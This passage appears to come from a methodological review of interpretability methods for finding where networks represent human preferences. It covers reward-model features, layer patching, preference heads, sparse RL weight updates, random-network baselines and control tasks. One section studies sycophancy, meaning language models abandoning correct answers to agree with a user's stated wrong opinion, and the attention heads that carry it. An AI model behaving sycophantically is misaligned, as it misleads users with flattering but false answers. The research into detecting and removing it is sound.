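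The researchers also asked GPT-4 which features were relevant to the task and set those to zero. Among the three film-review models, the average reward fell from 2.07 to 1.96 in one, fell from 1.95 to 1.69 in another, and stayed at 1.43 in the third. The effect is in the expected direction but small, and the researchers report no comparison with zeroing equally active features that GPT-4 considered irrelevant.

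### Locating preference tuning in a layer

Researchers can also use patching to compare a tuned model with its base model. Chaudhury (2025), in *Alignment Is Localized*, compared the 1-billion-parameter Llama 3.2 base model with its instruction-tuned version on 80 of Anthropic's comparison pairs. For each pair he measured how much more probable a model made the preferred answer than the rejected one. He then replaced one layer's activations in the base model with those from the tuned model and measured again.

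The patches raised the relative probability of the preferred answer, most of all in the middle layers. Patching in the other direction had little effect, as did substituting random noise or the base model's own activations. Chaudhury concludes that preference tuning acts mainly through a narrow band of middle layers.

Patching a whole layer cannot show which layer produced the information, because a layer's activations already contain the results of every layer below it. Replacing the base model's layer 8 activations with the tuned model's also carries over the effects of tuning on earlier layers. A large effect at layer 8 means the information is present by then and that the base model's remaining layers can use it. To find where it was produced, one would have to patch only what each layer adds.

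In a supporting analysis, Chaudhury fitted a regression with an L1 penalty to predict the patching effect from how far each layer's activations had moved during tuning. Only layer 8 kept a non-zero coefficient, but it was −0.18, so the effect was smaller for pairs where layer 8 had moved further. One would expect the opposite if the movement in layer 8 caused the improvement. Layer 8 may also have been selected over other correlated layers by chance, as can happen with duplicate units in a sparse probe.

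In a further test, four directions in the activations of layer 9 reproduced nearly the whole effect. According to the text, these directions account for about 15% of the variance, but the accompanying table gives a variance ratio of 0.986. If 0.986 is the share of variance, the test shows only that copying almost all of the activation reproduces almost all of the effect.

The two Llama models also differ in more than preferences. Instruction tuning teaches a model to respond to requests, and this alone could make sensible answers more probable. A better comparison would use two versions of one model, from immediately before and after preference training.

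### "Preference heads" for individual users

A reward model usually learns one score from many people's judgements, even where those people disagree. In *Preference Heads in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2026) instead searched for attention heads that adapt a language model's writing to one person. Attention heads are the components of a transformer that carry information from one token to another. The study focused on the user's style and choice of topics, as shown in past writing, rather than on whether the user approves of an answer.

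The model receives a task and a profile of the user, and the researchers measure how probable it finds the text that this user really wrote. They then mask one head and measure again. The head's score is the increase in loss:

$$\text{PCS}(h) = L(\text{head } h \text{ masked}) - L(\text{all heads working})$$

where $L$ is the average negative log-probability per token. The highest-scoring heads are the "preference heads".

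A head that the model needs for ordinary grammar would also score well, since masking it makes every text less probable. For example, suppose masking head X raises the loss by 0.30 with the user's profile and by 0.29 without it, while masking head Y raises it by 0.05 with the profile and not at all without it. The method ranks X first, although Y is the head that uses the profile. Subtracting the increase measured without the profile would leave 0.01 for X and 0.05 for Y.

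Different users' highest-scoring heads barely overlapped, which is some evidence against this explanation, because heads needed for grammar should score highly for everyone. But noise would also produce a small overlap, especially if each user supplied only a few texts. Splitting one person's texts in half and running the search on each half would show whether noise is the cause. If the top heads from the two halves overlap no more than those from two different people, the results are mostly noise.

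Zhang and colleagues used the preference heads to make a model's answers more personal. At each step, they scored each possible next token with the heads working and with them masked, then increased the difference between the two scores. If a token scores 2.0 with the heads and 1.5 without them, doubling the difference raises its score to 2.5.

With an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the method was slightly better than three existing ones at writing news headlines in a journalist's style, scoring 0.179 on a measure of word overlap with the real headline, against 0.177 for the next best. But it did worst of the four on titles of scholarly papers, scoring 0.324 against 0.353–0.401 for the others. Human judges comparing 100 headlines preferred the new method in 40% of cases and one of the existing methods in 34%, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

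As controls, the researchers replaced the preference heads with the same number of random heads and tried random masks. They write that random heads gave consistently worse results and random masks gave unstable ones, but they give no figures for either, so readers cannot tell how much the choice of heads matters. Random heads are also a weak control for the problem with grammar, and a stronger one would rank heads by their effect on text written by other people.

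### Selecting the parts that tuning changed

Another way to search a tuned model is to look only at the parts that differ from the base model. Marks and colleagues chose their layers this way. Tanwar and Atanasova tried choosing units this way and found that they were less influential than units chosen by average activation. The method seems more promising for weights, because reinforcement learning appears to leave most of them unchanged.

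*Reinforcement Learning Finetunes Small Subnetworks in Large Language Models* (Mukherjee, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) compared public language models before and after reinforcement learning, in which the paper includes DPO. This training left between 68.5% and 96% of the weights unchanged, while ordinary fine-tuning on example answers left only 6–15% unchanged. The weights changed by reinforcement learning were spread over almost every layer.

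The researchers also retrained the starting model, allowing only the changed weights to move. With DPO, 94% of the weights ended up within 0.00001 of their values in the first run, and accuracy on the test tasks was slightly higher. So the changed weights are enough to hold what the training taught. Comparing the model before and after training gives a mask of these weights without any search or labels.

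But rounding partly determines how many weights seem to change. Many language models store their weights in BF16, a 16-bit number format with few digits. Miahi and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Understanding and Exploiting Weight Update Sparsity for Communication-Efficient Distributed RL* that a change must exceed roughly 1/256 of a weight's size to show up in this format. A typical training step moves a weight by about 0.000003. For a weight of 0.02, the threshold is about 0.00008, so a change shows up only after around 26 steps in the same direction. A weight of 0.0005 can show a change after one step.

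Training affects nearly all the weights. Miahi and Belilovsky found that about 99% of them received a non-zero gradient at each step. *SparseRL-Sync* (2026) reports one run on a 30-billion-parameter model in which an update changed more than 99% of the weights stored as 32-bit numbers, but only 0.6% of their BF16 copies. A mask of the changes visible in BF16 therefore partly selects weights that were already small.

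The measured share of unchanged weights also depends on how they are counted. Mukherjee and colleagues treated two weights as equal if they differed by no more than 0.00001, whatever their size. *The Path Not Taken* (2025) used a test adapted to BF16 and found that 36–92% of weights were unchanged after reinforcement learning, compared with typically 0.6–18.8% after fine-tuning on examples. The difference between the two kinds of training remains, but the share of weights changed is uncertain.

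Even a real change in a weight may have nothing to do with preferences. Mukherjee and colleagues trained the same model once on preference comparisons and once on correct and incorrect maths answers. Of the weights that changed in the maths run, 67% also changed in the preference run, compared with 37% expected by chance. Many weights seem to change whatever the training is about. Rounding could explain part of this, since small weights cross the threshold more easily in every run. *Sparsity Curse* (2026) found that the updates from different reinforcement learning runs do not share common directions, so two runs can change the same weights in unrelated ways.

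The number of changed weights also depends on the training data. Mukherjee and colleagues found that DPO changed more than 92% of the weights when the training answers were unlike what the models would have written. Fine-tuning on a model's own correct answers, without reinforcement learning, changed only about 9%. A small share of changed weights therefore seems to indicate mainly that the training data were close to what the model already did.

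Selecting the weights that changed can also miss a predictor that existed before the further training. In the garden example, unit A detects when the owner is annoyed, and its activation lowers the score for picking. Suppose that further training punishes the agent for annoying her. The easiest adjustment is to strengthen A's weight on the picking score from −1 to −3. With three apples taken and the owner watching, picking and waiting used to tie at 1. Now picking scores −1, so the agent waits. Unit A and the weights leading into it haven't changed, so a mask of changed weights would include only the weight that acts on the prediction and leave out the predictor.

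The base model is a useful comparison for a probe. A researcher can train the same probe on the base model and the tuned model, using the same labels and texts. If the probe predicts human preferences equally well in both, the information was available before the feedback training. If the probe does better in the tuned model, the training either added information or made existing information easier to read.

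### How the searches compare

The studies differ in what they count as a preference, and none of their controls removes or patches random parts with equally large activations.

| Study | What was searched | Target | Size of the part found | Intervention | Control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tanwar and Atanasova | Units in reward models | Human choices for helpfulness and harmlessness | 10% of units | Zeroing units; patching between models | Random units |
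| Zhang and colleagues (SARM) | Sparse features in a reward model | Preference comparisons | At most 192 of 65,536 features per answer | Rescaling one feature's weight | Random encoder, for accuracy only |
| Marks and colleagues | Sparse features in tuned language models | Word ratings; toxic or inoffensive text | Features from five layers | Zeroing features that GPT-4 judged relevant | Regression with random weights |
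| Chaudhury | Layers of a tuned language model | Preferred over rejected answers | One layer of 16 | Patching into the base model | Noise; the base model's own activations |
| Zhang and colleagues (preference heads) | Attention heads | One user's style and topics | A small set of heads per user | Masking heads and exaggerating their effect | Random heads and masks, without figures |
| Mukherjee and colleagues | Weights changed by training | None; any change counts | 4–31.5% of weights | Retraining only those weights | Overlap expected by chance |

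## Testing whether the search created the predictor

A search can create a predictor that the agent never learned. Ramanujan and colleagues designed edge-popup to find accurate subnetworks in untrained networks, and it did. If a mask can turn random weights into a good image classifier, a mask that predicts preferences well in a trained agent isn't evidence that the agent learned anything about people.

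### Accurate subnetworks in random networks

The hardest test of edge-popup used ImageNet, a collection of photographs that a network must sort into 1,000 classes. Ramanujan and colleagues gave random weights to Wide ResNet-50, a large image network, and trained only the mask, which kept 30% of the weights.

| Network | Weights in use | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Trained ResNet-34 | 21.8 million | 73.3% |
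| Trained Wide ResNet-50 | 69 million | 78.1% |
| Subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50, weights of equal size | 20.6 million | 73.3% |
| Subnetwork of a random Wide ResNet-50, weights from a bell curve | 20.6 million | 67.95% |

The subnetwork was as accurate as a trained ResNet-34 of about the same size, but only when all the random weights in a layer had the same magnitude and differed in sign. With ordinary random weights, it was about five percentage points less accurate. These accuracies are for images outside the training set, so testing a mask on fresh data doesn't rule out that the search created the predictor.

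Ramanujan and colleagues explain the result by counting. Let $q$ be the probability that a given random subnetwork works as well as a trained network, and let $S$ be the number of subnetworks. The probability that none of them works is about $(1-q)^S$. If $q$ is one in a billion and there are ten billion subnetworks, that probability is about 0.00005. The formula treats subnetworks as independent, although they share weights, so it is more of an intuition than a proof. It does explain why wider networks gave better results, since $S$ grows very quickly with width.

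The search also used more than a million labelled photographs, and the mask stored what the search learned from them. A search with 50 labels has much less to learn from, so it should do worse on random weights, but we can only find out how much worse by running it.

### Running the same search on a reset network

Cao and colleagues made this comparison for BERT. They ran their mask search on the trained network, on a copy with random weights everywhere except the word embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each word at the network's input), and on a fully random copy. The table includes two other methods: a probe with one hidden layer, and fine-tuning, which adjusts all of BERT's weights. Dependency parsing means identifying which word each word in a sentence depends on, and how.

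| Task | Method | Trained | Reset except embeddings | Fully reset |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency parsing | Mask | 86.86 | 54.31 | 39.84 |
| Dependency parsing | Probe | 76.65 | 54.09 | 42.81 |
| Dependency parsing | Fine-tuning | 89.93 | 79.10 | 74.48 |
| Parts of speech | Mask | 93.39 | 87.53 | 71.53 |
| Parts of speech | Probe | 90.25 | 86.53 | 69.16 |
| Parts of speech | Fine-tuning | 95.69 | 86.47 | 84.42 |

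In dependency parsing, the mask scored 33 points higher on the trained network than on the network that kept only its embeddings. The search alone could not have produced that difference, because it had the same labels and the same freedom to choose a mask in both cases.

The gap is only 6 points for parts of speech, but this is weak evidence about what BERT learned. The embeddings still identify each word, and most words nearly always have the same part of speech, so a predictor that ignores the rest of the sentence gets most answers right. Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020) found the same thing in other languages in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*. They tested 11 languages, and BERT's activations gave their probes more information about parts of speech than fixed word vectors did in only 5 of them.

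A preference can also be too easy to predict. The number of apples is visible in the image, and much of that information will survive a pass through random weights. Even if the trained agent scores only 0.92 against a reset agent's 0.88, it may have learned a great deal about the human that predicting this label doesn't measure.

Fine-tuning scored highest on the trained network, but in dependency parsing it scored only 11 points lower on the reset network. Because fine-tuning can change every weight, it can learn much of the task from scratch. So the method that gives the best predictor may be a poor way to find out what the agent had already learned. This matters for the 2021 follow-up, in which agent fine-tuning did best in the apple game. Neither Wichers nor *Extraction of human preferences* reports a search on a reset agent.

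In the trained BERT, the surviving weights clustered in different layers for different tasks, but in the network that kept only its embeddings, they were spread evenly over the layers. An even spread in a trained agent would therefore suggest that the search created the predictor, though a small agent may have too few layers to show the difference.

### Choosing what to reset

There are several ways to reset a network, and a trained network outperforms some resets more easily than others. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) tested three on language models with up to 6.9 billion parameters. The first restored the weights from before training. The other two drew new random weights with the same average and variance as each trained weight matrix, and one of these kept the trained embeddings. The researchers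 trained sparse autoencoders on each version. A language model described what each feature responded to, and the researchers scored how well the descriptions predicted where the feature was active.

In many settings, features from random networks scored about as well as those from trained ones. The random networks' features mostly responded to one or a few tokens, whereas the trained networks' features became less tied to single tokens in later layers. A feature with a clear description, such as "the human is annoyed", could therefore come from an untrained network. Games may be less prone to this problem than text. Heap and colleagues cite a chess study in which sparse autoencoders found much more meaningful structure in trained networks than in random ones.

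On several measures, the networks with matched weight sizes resembled the trained network more closely than the network restored to its starting weights did. Matching the sizes is therefore the stricter test. A researcher should also use several random resets and tune the search separately for each kind of network. Otherwise, the reset network might perform worse only because the search settings suited the trained one.

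*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) lists more specific comparisons, including networks with only one block reset, partly trained networks, and randomly rotated activations. Resetting only the agent's later layers would show whether they add anything to what the early layers extract from the image. Rotation is useful for testing searches among units because it mixes the units together but preserves everything an ordinary linear probe can read. If the best single unit predicts preferences just as well after the rotation, the original units were no better for this purpose than random combinations of them.

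### Measuring a probe in bits

It also helps to know how much a search could have learned by itself. Cao and colleagues measured this as the number of bits needed to send the finished probe to someone who already has the network. A mask value is a yes-or-no choice, so it costs one bit. An ordinary weight that lies between $a$ and $b$, with a precision of $\epsilon$, costs

$$\log_2\frac{b-a}{\epsilon}$$

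bits. For a weight between −1 and 1 with a precision of 0.01, this is about 7.6. Because the right precision is debatable, Cao and colleagues plotted the hidden-layer probe twice, at 1 bit and at 32 bits per weight. Even their narrowest version of this probe has 1,536 weights, so it costs between 1,536 and 49,152 bits.

The mask gave higher accuracy for any number of bits. It still did well at part-of-speech tagging and dependency parsing with only 72 bits, one for each of BERT's large matrices. The hidden-layer probe's accuracy dropped sharply at about 20,000 bits. Neither count includes the output layer that both methods trained.

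Fifty yes-or-no labels contain at most 50 bits. A free mask over $d$ weights has $d$ bits, so in a layer of even 1,000 weights there will usually be many masks that fit all the labels, whatever they are. A standard result from learning theory gives a sense of how many labels would rule this out. With $n$ independent labelled states, there is a 95% chance that no mask's true error rate exceeds its error on those states by more than

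$$\sqrt{\frac{d\ln 2 + \ln 20}{2n}}$$

With 72 mask values and 50 labels, this bound is 0.73. Random guessing is wrong half the time, so a bound of 0.73 guarantees nothing. Lowering it to 0.1 would take about 2,600 labels. If the mask instead had one value for each unit's weights in each matrix, or 55,296 values in all, lowering the bound to 0.1 would take 1.9 million labels.

The formula covers the worst case, and real searches often do much better. For example, it would have given no guarantee for the random Wide ResNet-50, which did well on new photographs. But a perfect fit to 50 labels is no evidence, and even a 72-bit mask needs testing on states the search didn't use.

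### The best of many useless units

Searches among units have a similar problem. In 2009 researchers put a dead salmon in a brain scanner, showed it photographs of people in social situations, and found parts of its brain that seemed to respond. They had tested many places in the brain without correcting for the number of tests. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reproduces the mistake with 300 film reviews and a BERT with random weights. Some directions in the model's activations correlated "significantly" with whether a review was positive.

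The size of the effect is easy to calculate for a search with few labels. If $n_1$ labelled states satisfy the human and $n_0$ don't, a useless unit's AUC varies around 0.5 with a standard deviation of

$$\sqrt{\frac{n_1+n_0+1}{12\,n_1 n_0}}$$

With 25 states of each kind, the standard deviation is $\sqrt{51/7500}$, or about 0.08. The highest of 512 independent values from a bell curve is on average about 3.04 standard deviations above the mean, so the best of 512 useless units should reach about 0.75. If the search also accepts units that are low when the human is content, it has twice as many chances, and the best should reach about 0.77. Real units are partly correlated, which lowers these figures somewhat.

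On 500 fresh states, half of them satisfying, the lucky unit's AUC falls back to around 0.5, with a standard deviation of 0.026. Wichers tested on 500 separate states, so luck probably doesn't explain the best unit's AUC of 0.88 in the apple game. Even the best of a million useless units, picked on those same 500 states, would have reached only about 0.63. By the same reasoning, the no-penalty agent's 0.73 isn't luck either. That agent's best unit probably tracked something visible that goes along with the human's anger, such as the number of apples.

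These calculations assume that the labelled states are independent, but neighbouring moments in a game are not. In the extreme case, 50 states might come from ten episodes, each contributing five nearly identical moments with the same label. The search then has only ten independent examples. If five episodes are satisfying and five are not, a useless unit has a 1 in 252 chance of ranking all the satisfying ones on top. Among 512 such units, about two would have a perfect AUC of 1. A researcher should therefore count episodes as well as states.

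### Shuffling the labels

A researcher can shuffle the labels and rerun the whole search on them. Repeating this many times shows how high the search can score by chance. Unlike the formula, this test automatically accounts for correlated units. If neighbouring states share labels, the researcher should shuffle whole episodes, because shuffling single states would make high chance scores seem rarer than they are.

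*From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) applies this method to a probe that predicted which kind of response a language model was about to give to a question about conflicting values. The probe had 8,192 inputs and only 100 examples, so it could fit the training data perfectly even without a real signal. The researchers chose its settings and measured its accuracy on separate data, then repeated the entire procedure 200 times per layer with shuffled labels. They repeated the choice of settings too, because that choice can also improve the result by chance.

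The number of shuffles limits how strong the evidence can be. *Learning to Read Out* (2026) points out that with 20 shuffles, the smallest possible p-value is 1/21, or about 0.048, even if the real labels beat every shuffle. Someone who searches 12 layers and corrects for making 12 comparisons would need a p-value below about 0.004, which takes at least 239 shuffles.

But shuffling does not address the objection from random networks. Shuffled labels contain no pattern to learn, so a search that can build a predictor out of any network will still pass this test easily. In *From Encoding to Generation* (2026), a probe used a language model's activations to sort texts into ten emotions and was right 63.6% of the time. With shuffled training labels, its accuracy was 10.6%, almost exactly chance. But a simple classifier that only counted words was right 54.6% of the time. The probe's 9-point lead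 over word counts is a better measure of what the activations added than its 53-point lead over shuffled labels.

### Control tasks

*Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks* (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) proposed a random task that a probe can still learn. Hewitt and Liang gave every word in the vocabulary a random part of speech and kept it the same wherever the word appeared, so "cat" might always count as a verb. Nothing in a language model's training would lead it to represent these labels, so a probe can succeed only by recognising each word and memorising its label. They defined a probe's selectivity as its accuracy on the real task minus its accuracy on the random one.

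On ELMo, an early language model, a linear probe reached 97.2% on real parts of speech and 71.2% on random ones, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with one hidden layer reached 97.3% and 92.8%, for a selectivity of only 4.5, so it could have learned almost any labelling. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 lowered the random score to 80.6% and the real score by only 0.1 points. Dropout, a popular way of restraining a network by randomly switching off units during training, didn't reliably improve selectivity.

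Control tasks can also reveal an effect of training that is not visible in ordinary accuracy. A linear probe scored 96.6% on ELMo's second layer and 96.3% on an untrained network that processed the same word embeddings, but selectivity was 31.4 on ELMo and 20.6 on the untrained network. Hewitt and Liang take this to mean that the probe on the untrained network relied more on recognising individual words.

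Pimentel and colleagues dispute the reasoning behind control tasks. They point out that, with a perfect probe and unlimited data, a network's activations would never predict better than the raw input, so the two can differ only in how easy the information is to extract. They also object that selectivity favours probes that memorise poorly, although memorising words is part of knowing a language. Their first point doesn't undermine Wichers's proposal, but it means any result should be reported with the number of labels the search used.

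*Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on a control task dropped substantially when the researchers probed a random model instead of a trained one. Accuracy on a control task therefore depends on the network as well as the probe's own ability, so a control task can't replace a reset network.

A control task for an agent needs a substitute for the word. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses position in the model's reasoning. Its probes predicted whether a hidden state would lead to success, and they could have done well by learning which positions usually have successful states. One control gave each position a fixed random label. The other shuffled the real labels among states at the same position, which kept each position's success rate but removed any other pattern. All 50 probes beat the shuffled version, by an average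 of 0.28 AUC in one model and 0.26 in the other.

In the apple game, the researcher could shuffle labels among states with the same number of apples. If the human's anger depends only on that number, all the labels in a group are the same and shuffling changes nothing. The predictor and its control then score the same, as they should, because there is nothing to predict beyond the count. If each human has its own limit, a predictor that has learned the limit should clearly outperform its control.

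The way the data is divided also affects the control. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss* (2026), the tasks on word sequences share no sequences between training and testing, so memorised labels can't help in testing. This is a good precaution, but it also means the control can't score better than chance. *Have I Seen Enough?* (2026) uses controls of this kind to check that the experiment is set up correctly, and takes its evidence from baselines that could score well.

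That study looked for signs that a model had seen enough of a video to answer a question. Its baselines included elapsed time, the model's own confidence, and simple measures of brightness, contrast and motion, which scored between 0.58 and 0.66, where chance was 0.5. The apple game also needs an elapsed-time baseline, because an agent that has played longer has usually taken more apples. *Excess Separability* (2026), on detecting whether a model has already seen test questions, also requires a random-label task and the best classifier that can be built from surface differences.

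### The comparisons to run

A search on an agent needs six comparisons, all with the same number of labels:

1. Run the search on several reset agents with matched weight sizes.
2. Run it on an agent that played the same game but had no incentive to predict the human. Use the same images for both agents.
3. Train a predictor on the observations alone, and others on simple shortcuts such as the apple count and the clock.
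4. Repeat the whole search with shuffled labels, both across all episodes and within groups that share an obvious feature.
5. Score the final predictor once on new episodes.
6. Repeat the search with new seeds and new sets of labels, and compare the units or weights it selects.

The researcher should fit the simple baselines on the same data splits as the predictor, as *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) does with classifiers that see only the text of a prompt. That paper also estimates uncertainty by resampling the prompts 1,000 times and recalculating the scores. For an agent, it would be better to resample whole episodes and calculate the uncertainty of the difference between two predictors' scores instead of each score separately.

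In the sixth comparison, large masks overlap a lot by chance. On the measure that Xu and colleagues used for value neurons, two random masks that each keep 75% of the weights have an overlap of 0.60. This falls to 0.33 at 50% and 0.005 at 1%. So an overlap of 0.6 would be no better than chance for the 75% mask in the 2021 apple game, but far above chance for a 1% mask.

| Pattern of results | What one can conclude |
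|---|---|
| High score on the states used in the search, about 0.5 on new episodes | The search fitted the labels by luck. |
| High score on the test states even with shuffled training labels | The experiment has a fault, such as test labels leaking into the search. |
| Trained and reset agents score about the same | The search or the visible input accounts for the score. There is no evidence that the agent learned the preference. |
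| Trained agent beats reset agents but not the agent without the incentive | Playing the game produced useful features, but there is no sign that having to predict the human mattered. |
| Trained agent beats both, but a predictor on the observations does as well | The incentive changed what the network represents, but using the network saves no labels. |
| Trained agent beats both and the observations, but repeated searches select different parts | The network makes the preference easier to read, but the search hasn't shown where it is. |
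| As above, but repeated searches select the same small part | Training with the incentive made the preference easier to read, and this part reliably carries it. |
| Every predictor scores about 0.5 | Either the search failed or the information isn't there. A search for something known to be in the network would help decide. |

In the 2020 apple game, the agent's activations predicted preferences better than either the images or the no-penalty agent did. But Wichers reports no results for a reset agent or for shuffled labels, and does not say whether repeated searches picked the same units. The 2021 subnetwork search scored 0.73, well below the 0.89 from observations alone. If a reset agent scored 0.5 in the same search, the mask would at least have found something that training put there, but if the reset agent also scored 0.73, we could not learn anything about the trained agent from the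 mask.

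## Testing whether the network uses it

A part of a network can pass all these comparisons and still have no effect on what the agent does. Suppose the garden agent had a third unit, C, that computed exactly what A computes but had only zero outgoing weights. A probe could read the owner's annoyance as accurately from C as from A, but the scores for picking and waiting would not depend on C.

Norton (2026), in *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, found active units that barely affected the score of an agent trained on the Atari game Freeway, in which the player crosses a busy road. The image-processing layers kept their random starting weights, and only the later layers learned. In one agent, removing all four active units in the first trained layer changed the score from 22.0 to 21.9. In another agent, removing all five cut the score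 from 20.8 to zero. An agent can do fairly well without using the image, because holding "up" throughout the game earns about 65% of the best possible score.

A part that the agent doesn't use could still serve as a reward signal if it predicts the human's preferences. But Wichers argues that agents learn the human's preferences because they need them, and an unused part is no evidence for that. Training also put no pressure on such a part to stay accurate, so it may be less reliable in new situations.

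### Necessity, sufficiency and specificity

To test whether an agent uses a part of its network, researchers change the part's activation and observe the agent's behaviour. The part is necessary for a behaviour if removing it stops the behaviour. It is sufficient if supplying its activation causes the behaviour in a state where the behaviour would not normally occur. It is specific if these changes leave the agent's other skills intact.

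Unit A meets all these conditions. Without it, the agent picks the fifth apple even while the owner watches, so A is necessary. With four apples taken and the owner away, A's activation is 0 and the agent picks. Setting the activation to 2 changes the score for picking from 1 to −1 and the score for waiting from 0 to 2. The agent now waits, so A is sufficient. When the owner is content, removing A makes no difference because its activation is already 0, so A is specific.

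### What to put in the part's place

Zero ablation removes a part by setting its activation to zero. Mean ablation sets the activation to its average over many states, and resampling ablation sets it to its value in a randomly chosen state. The table shows what each does to the garden agent after it has taken four apples. The owner watches half the time, so A's average activation is 1.

| Activation of A | Owner watching | Owner away |
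|---|---|---|
| Normal | Waits | Picks |
| Zero | Picks | Picks |
| Mean | Waits | Waits |
| Resampled | Picks half the time | Picks half the time |

With every method, the agent stops responding to whether the owner is watching. But someone who tried mean ablation only while she was watching would see the agent wait as usual, and might conclude that it doesn't need A.

Each method can also give the later layers activations that never occurred in training. Zero is a normal activation for A, but not for a unit that always lies between 4 and 6. Setting a unit to its average has the same problem if the unit is always either 0 or 2, since it is never 1. Resampling uses only real activations, but it can combine ones that never occur together. Suppose it sets A to 2 when the agent has taken no apples. B is then 5, although B never exceeds 1 in any state where A is 2 without intervention. Picking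 scores 3 and waiting scores 2, so the agent picks, and A looks less influential than it is.

Activation patching can create the same impossible combinations. It works like resampling, except that the researcher chooses the state to copy from. Copying activations from a state where the owner is annoyed into one where she is content tests sufficiency, and copying them the other way tests necessity.

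Nadaf (2026), in *reward-lens*, a single-author preprint, presents a software library for studying reward models that can check for such combinations. It measures how far the patched activations $h$ are from normal ones, using the Mahalanobis distance:

$$D = \sqrt{(h-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (h-\mu)}$$

Here $\mu$ is the average of the normal activations, and $\Sigma$ describes how much each unit varies and which units vary together. Suppose two units each have a standard deviation of 1 and their correlation is −0.9, so one is usually low when the other is high. If one is a standard deviation above its average and the other is a standard deviation below, $D$ is about 1.0. If both are a standard deviation above, $D$ is about 4.5, although neither activation is unusual by itself. A large distance is harmless if the difference doesn't affect the later layers, so a patch is suspicious when it lands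 far from normal activations and also has a large effect.

### The value unit in a Pong agent

The choice between zero and mean ablation matters for one of Norton's results. In an agent that played Pong, only three of the 64 units in the first trained layer were active (units 42, 47 and 54). Removing unit 54 cut the agent's score from 19.4 to 7.4, on a scale from −21 to 21. Yet unit 54 is almost useless for predicting whether the agent will move up, move down or stay. It scored 0.014 on a measure of how well a unit's activation separates these actions, compared with 0.724 for unit 42 and 0.801 for unit 47.

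Norton concludes that unit 54 encodes value, the reward that the agent can expect from a state onwards. However, unit 54's correlation with the agent's value estimate (0.516) was barely higher than unit 42's (0.513). Encoding value also can't explain the lower score by itself, because this kind of agent uses its value estimate during training but not to choose actions afterwards. Unit 54 must therefore also influence the choice of action, perhaps in combination with the other two units.

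Alternatively, unit 54 might be active most of the time. Setting it to zero would then remove a roughly constant amount from the inputs to the next layer and upset the balance between the actions. Mean ablation, which fixes the unit at its average, could test this. If the agent still played well, it would need the unit's constant contribution but not the changes that correlate with value. The result also comes from a single agent.

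### Telling a specific effect from general damage

Removing enough of a network will stop almost any behaviour. Norton removed all the active units in the same layer from six other Pong agents, and every agent's score fell to −21. Three of these agents had between 5 and 11 active units, but the other three used all 64, so the test removed their whole layer. The effects of the ablations by Xu and colleagues and by Tanwar and Atanasova might also be due to how much was removed rather than which part.

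Chen, Ying and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Mechanisms of Sycophantic Agreement in Language Models*, found a better way to test specificity. Sycophancy is the tendency of language models to agree with users even when they are wrong. The target here was the user's stated opinion on a factual question, which is different from whether an answer satisfies the user. The researchers chose multiple-choice questions that a model answered correctly by itself but got wrong when the user named a wrong answer, as in "I believe the answer is (B)". They copied the output of one attention head at a time from the plain run into the run with the opinion, and measured how far this restored the correct answer. If $\Delta$ is the model's score for the correct answer minus its score for the user's answer, then

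$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\Delta_{\text{patched}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}{\Delta_{\text{plain}} - \Delta_{\text{opinion}}}$$

For example, if $\Delta$ is 4 in the plain run, −2 with the opinion and 1 after the patch, the recovery is 3/6, or 0.5.

A head could score well because it helps to produce answers of any kind. As a control, Chen and colleagues wrote prompts containing no user opinion and swapped the letters of two options, which also changes the model's answer, but for a legitimate reason. In an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, the influential heads from layer 17 onwards affected the answer in both situations. Some heads in earlier layers had a large effect only when the user had stated an opinion. Ablating a small set of these earlier heads removed most of the sycophancy and barely reduced accuracy on the plain questions.

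This control is stricter than removing random heads, because it involves the same kind of change in the output. In the two other models that Chen and colleagues tested, however, more heads carried the opinion. When the user only asked "Are you sure?" without naming an answer, the ten most influential early heads included four of the original ten. A part of the network that carries what people state openly may therefore not carry what they only hint at.

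### Contributions to a reward and effects on it

With a reward model, it is tempting to skip interventions altogether, because the score is a sum. Each layer of a transformer has an attention block and a second block called an MLP. Each block adds its output to a running list of numbers, the residual stream, and the reward is a weighted sum of the final list. The reward $r$ therefore splits into contributions from every block:

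$$r = w \cdot h_{\text{embed}} + \sum_{\ell} \big( w \cdot \text{attn}_\ell + w \cdot \text{mlp}_\ell \big) + b$$

Here $w$ holds the weights of the final scoring layer, $h_{\text{embed}}$ is the input embedding and $b$ is a constant. The split is exact if $w$ includes the effect of the final normalisation, a step that rescales the whole list.

Nadaf calculated these contributions for two public reward models, Skywork and ArmoRM, on about 695 preference pairs each. Both models have 8 billion parameters and 32 layers. On pairs about helpfulness, safety and correctness, the last MLP was among the ten largest contributors at least 96% of the time.

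Nadaf then compared the contributions with the results of patching, using only one pair per category, or three for each model, because patching every block for a single pair took about half an hour. Nadaf replaced the output of each of the 64 blocks on the preferred answer with its output on the rejected answer, and ranked the blocks by how much the reward changed. The table gives the rank correlation between that ranking and the ranking by contribution. A correlation of −1 would mean the two rankings were in opposite orders.

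| Pair | Skywork | ArmoRM |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | −0.445 | −0.282 |
| Correctness | −0.255 | +0.125 |
| Safety | −0.067 | +0.075 |
| Average | −0.256 | −0.027 |

Three pairs are too few to establish how contribution and effect usually correlate in either model, but they show that a block's contribution can be a poor predictor of its effect. For the Skywork helpfulness pair, the last three MLPs made the largest contributions (5.60, 1.90 and 0.91) but had almost no effect when patched. The largest effects came from patching the first MLP (30.31), the second MLP (11.53) and the first attention block (6.09).

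Nadaf's explanation is that other blocks can make up for a missing late block, but nothing can replace the early ones. In an invented example, an early block, E, produces a signal of 5 that the scoring layer ignores. A later block, L, reads this signal and adds 5 to the reward. An even later block, M, adds E's signal minus L's output, which is normally 0.

| Block | Contribution to the reward | Change in reward if removed |
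|---|---|---|
| E | 0 | −5 |
| L | 5 | 0 |
| M | 0 | 0 |

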